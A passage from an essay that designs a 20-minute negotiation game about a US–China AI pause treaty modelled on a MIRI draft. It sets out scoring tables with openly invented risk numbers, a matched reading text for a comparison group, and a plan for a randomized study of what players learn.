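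A designer who wants to adapt *World Climate* for AI would face two problems. First, the game uses a climate model, C-ROADS, that closely reproduces data going back to 1850, and players can change uncertain numbers in it, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. No record exists of how countries behave under an AI pause treaty, so designers can't check an AI game's rules against past data. Second, *World Climate* gives all players the same goal. Making the prevention of superintelligence the goal of a treaty game would presuppose that it should be prevented, which supporters and opponents of a pause dispute.

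An older game had a purpose closer to that of a pause-treaty game. In 1983 Ground Zero, an American group that wanted to educate the public about nuclear war, released the *Firebreaks War-Peace Game*. Goodreads lists *What About the Russians- and Nuclear War?* as its companion book. No evaluation of the game appears to be available, so it isn't evidence that such games work.

### A 20-minute pause-treaty game

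The creators of *Intelligence Rising* tried to make a much shorter version, and Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that "it just doesn't work". The shortest version takes about three hours, so a 20-minute game has to teach much less. The design below aims to show players what the MIRI draft would require and that the value of a treaty depends on the danger.

Four people play, two for the United States and two for China. They need a ten-sided die, a facts sheet and a scoring sheet. Players can't change the facts sheet, which describes the MIRI draft. The numbers on the scoring sheet are all invented and printed in pencil gray, and players can cross out any of them.

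The danger starts at 8, which means an 80% chance of harm if there is no treaty. The two teams negotiate and choose three of these five terms, each of which lowers the danger:

| Treaty term | Loss of control | Misuse | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Restrict research that makes training cheaper | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bring in other countries | −2 | −2 | 0 |
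| Restrict access to dangerous models | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Limit replacing workers with AI | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The first three terms reflect the MIRI draft. The other two go beyond it, and the sheet says so.

Each country starts with 6 points for the benefits of AI and loses 1 for each term. If either team refuses to sign, nobody loses any benefits, but the danger stays at 8.

If both sign, each team secretly writes "comply" or "cheat". A team that cheats rolls the die. On a 1 to 5, the inspectors catch it, and it loses 2 benefit points and has to stop cheating. On a 6 to 10, it gains 2 benefit points, and the limit on large training runs no longer lowers the danger for anyone. If both teams get away with cheating, that reduction in danger is lost only once. Finally, someone rolls the die for the world, and the harm happens if the roll is at or below the danger level.

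Suppose the teams choose the first three terms and both comply:

Loss of control: 8 − 3 − 2 − 2 = 1, a 10% chance of harm

Misuse: 8 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 4, a 40% chance

Job loss: 8 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 7, a 70% chance

The players can then replace the limit on research with a limit on access to dangerous models. That lowers the chance of harm through misuse from 40% to 20% but raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 30%.

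They can also change how good the inspectors are. If one country cheats when the danger is loss of control, the averages are:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Cheating country's average gain or loss | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.2 points | 34% |
| 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 90% | −1.6 points | 13% |

The game has no winner because combining safety and benefits into one score would require deciding how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and people disagree about that.

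| Minutes | What the players do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Read the facts sheet and form teams |
| 3–8 | Play a round in which the danger is loss of control |
| 8–12 | Score the same treaty against misuse, swap one term if they like, and roll again |
| 12–15 | Change any numbers they disagree with and calculate the new result |
| 15–20 | Discuss what they changed and why |

Players who disagree about how dangerous AI is can each use the number they believe. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can replace the 8 with a 1. The treaty then lowers the chance of losing control only from 10% to zero, and each country still gives up half of its benefits. Someone who considers disaster certain can start at 10, and the same three terms then leave a 30% chance of harm.

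In the discussion, someone should read out the job column, which surprises people who expect a pause to protect them from layoffs. The players should also say what the game leaves out, such as a way to end the pause, attacks on data centers and changes of government.

### The text to test it against

The comparison group should get the same facts and invented numbers as the players, but without roles, dice or choices. They read the text below in groups of four and discuss it until 20 minutes have passed, so they spend as much time on the subject as the players do, and in the same kind of group.

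This draft treaty would ban training AI models above a certain size and restrict research that makes training cheaper. You could keep using today's chatbots if inspectors can check the chips they run on. Owners would have to switch off any of those chips that inspectors can't check.

The United States and China would both have to stop, and they would press other countries to join. Inspectors would look for cheating, but the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies. As a last resort, a member could attack a data center that broke the rules. The treaty has no end date and could last for decades. The proposal acknowledges that people would miss out on some of AI's benefits.

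"How much the treaty would help depends on what you are worried about. Imagine that without it there is an 80% chance of harm. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, the treaty might lower that chance to 10%. If the danger is terrorists using AI, the treaty might lower it only to 40%, because they could keep using models they have already downloaded. Limiting access to dangerous models would help more. If the danger is losing your job, the chance might still be 70%, because companies could replace you with the AI they already have. Limits on replacing workers would protect you better."

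"A country might cheat. If inspectors had an even chance of catching it, the 10% could rise to 25%. If they nearly always caught it, the figure would be about 13%.

"We made up all these percentages to show how the reasoning works. You may think AI is much safer than this, or that inspectors would do much worse. You can try other numbers to see whether you change your mind about the treaty."

The players' fact sheet should be the first two paragraphs, word for word, so that neither group gets a clearer description of the treaty.

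Both groups then answer the eight true-or-false statements about the MIRI draft and a question about a danger that neither the game nor the text mentions: "Suppose you were worried that one company would use AI to seize power. Which treaty terms would matter most, and why?" People who have only memorized the table will struggle with that question. Two people who don't know who played the game can score the answers as accurate, unclear or flawed.

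Players should also be asked where the 10% figure came from. If many answer that it is an expert forecast, the game has given them a new misconception, even if they did well on everything else.

Researchers should randomly assign groups of four to play the game or read the text. People in the same group influence each other, so the study needs more participants than one that tests people separately. If answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many, which raises a planned 385 players and 385 readers to about 500 of each. If the readers do as well as the players when both take the test again a month later, an organizer can hand out the text instead of running the game.
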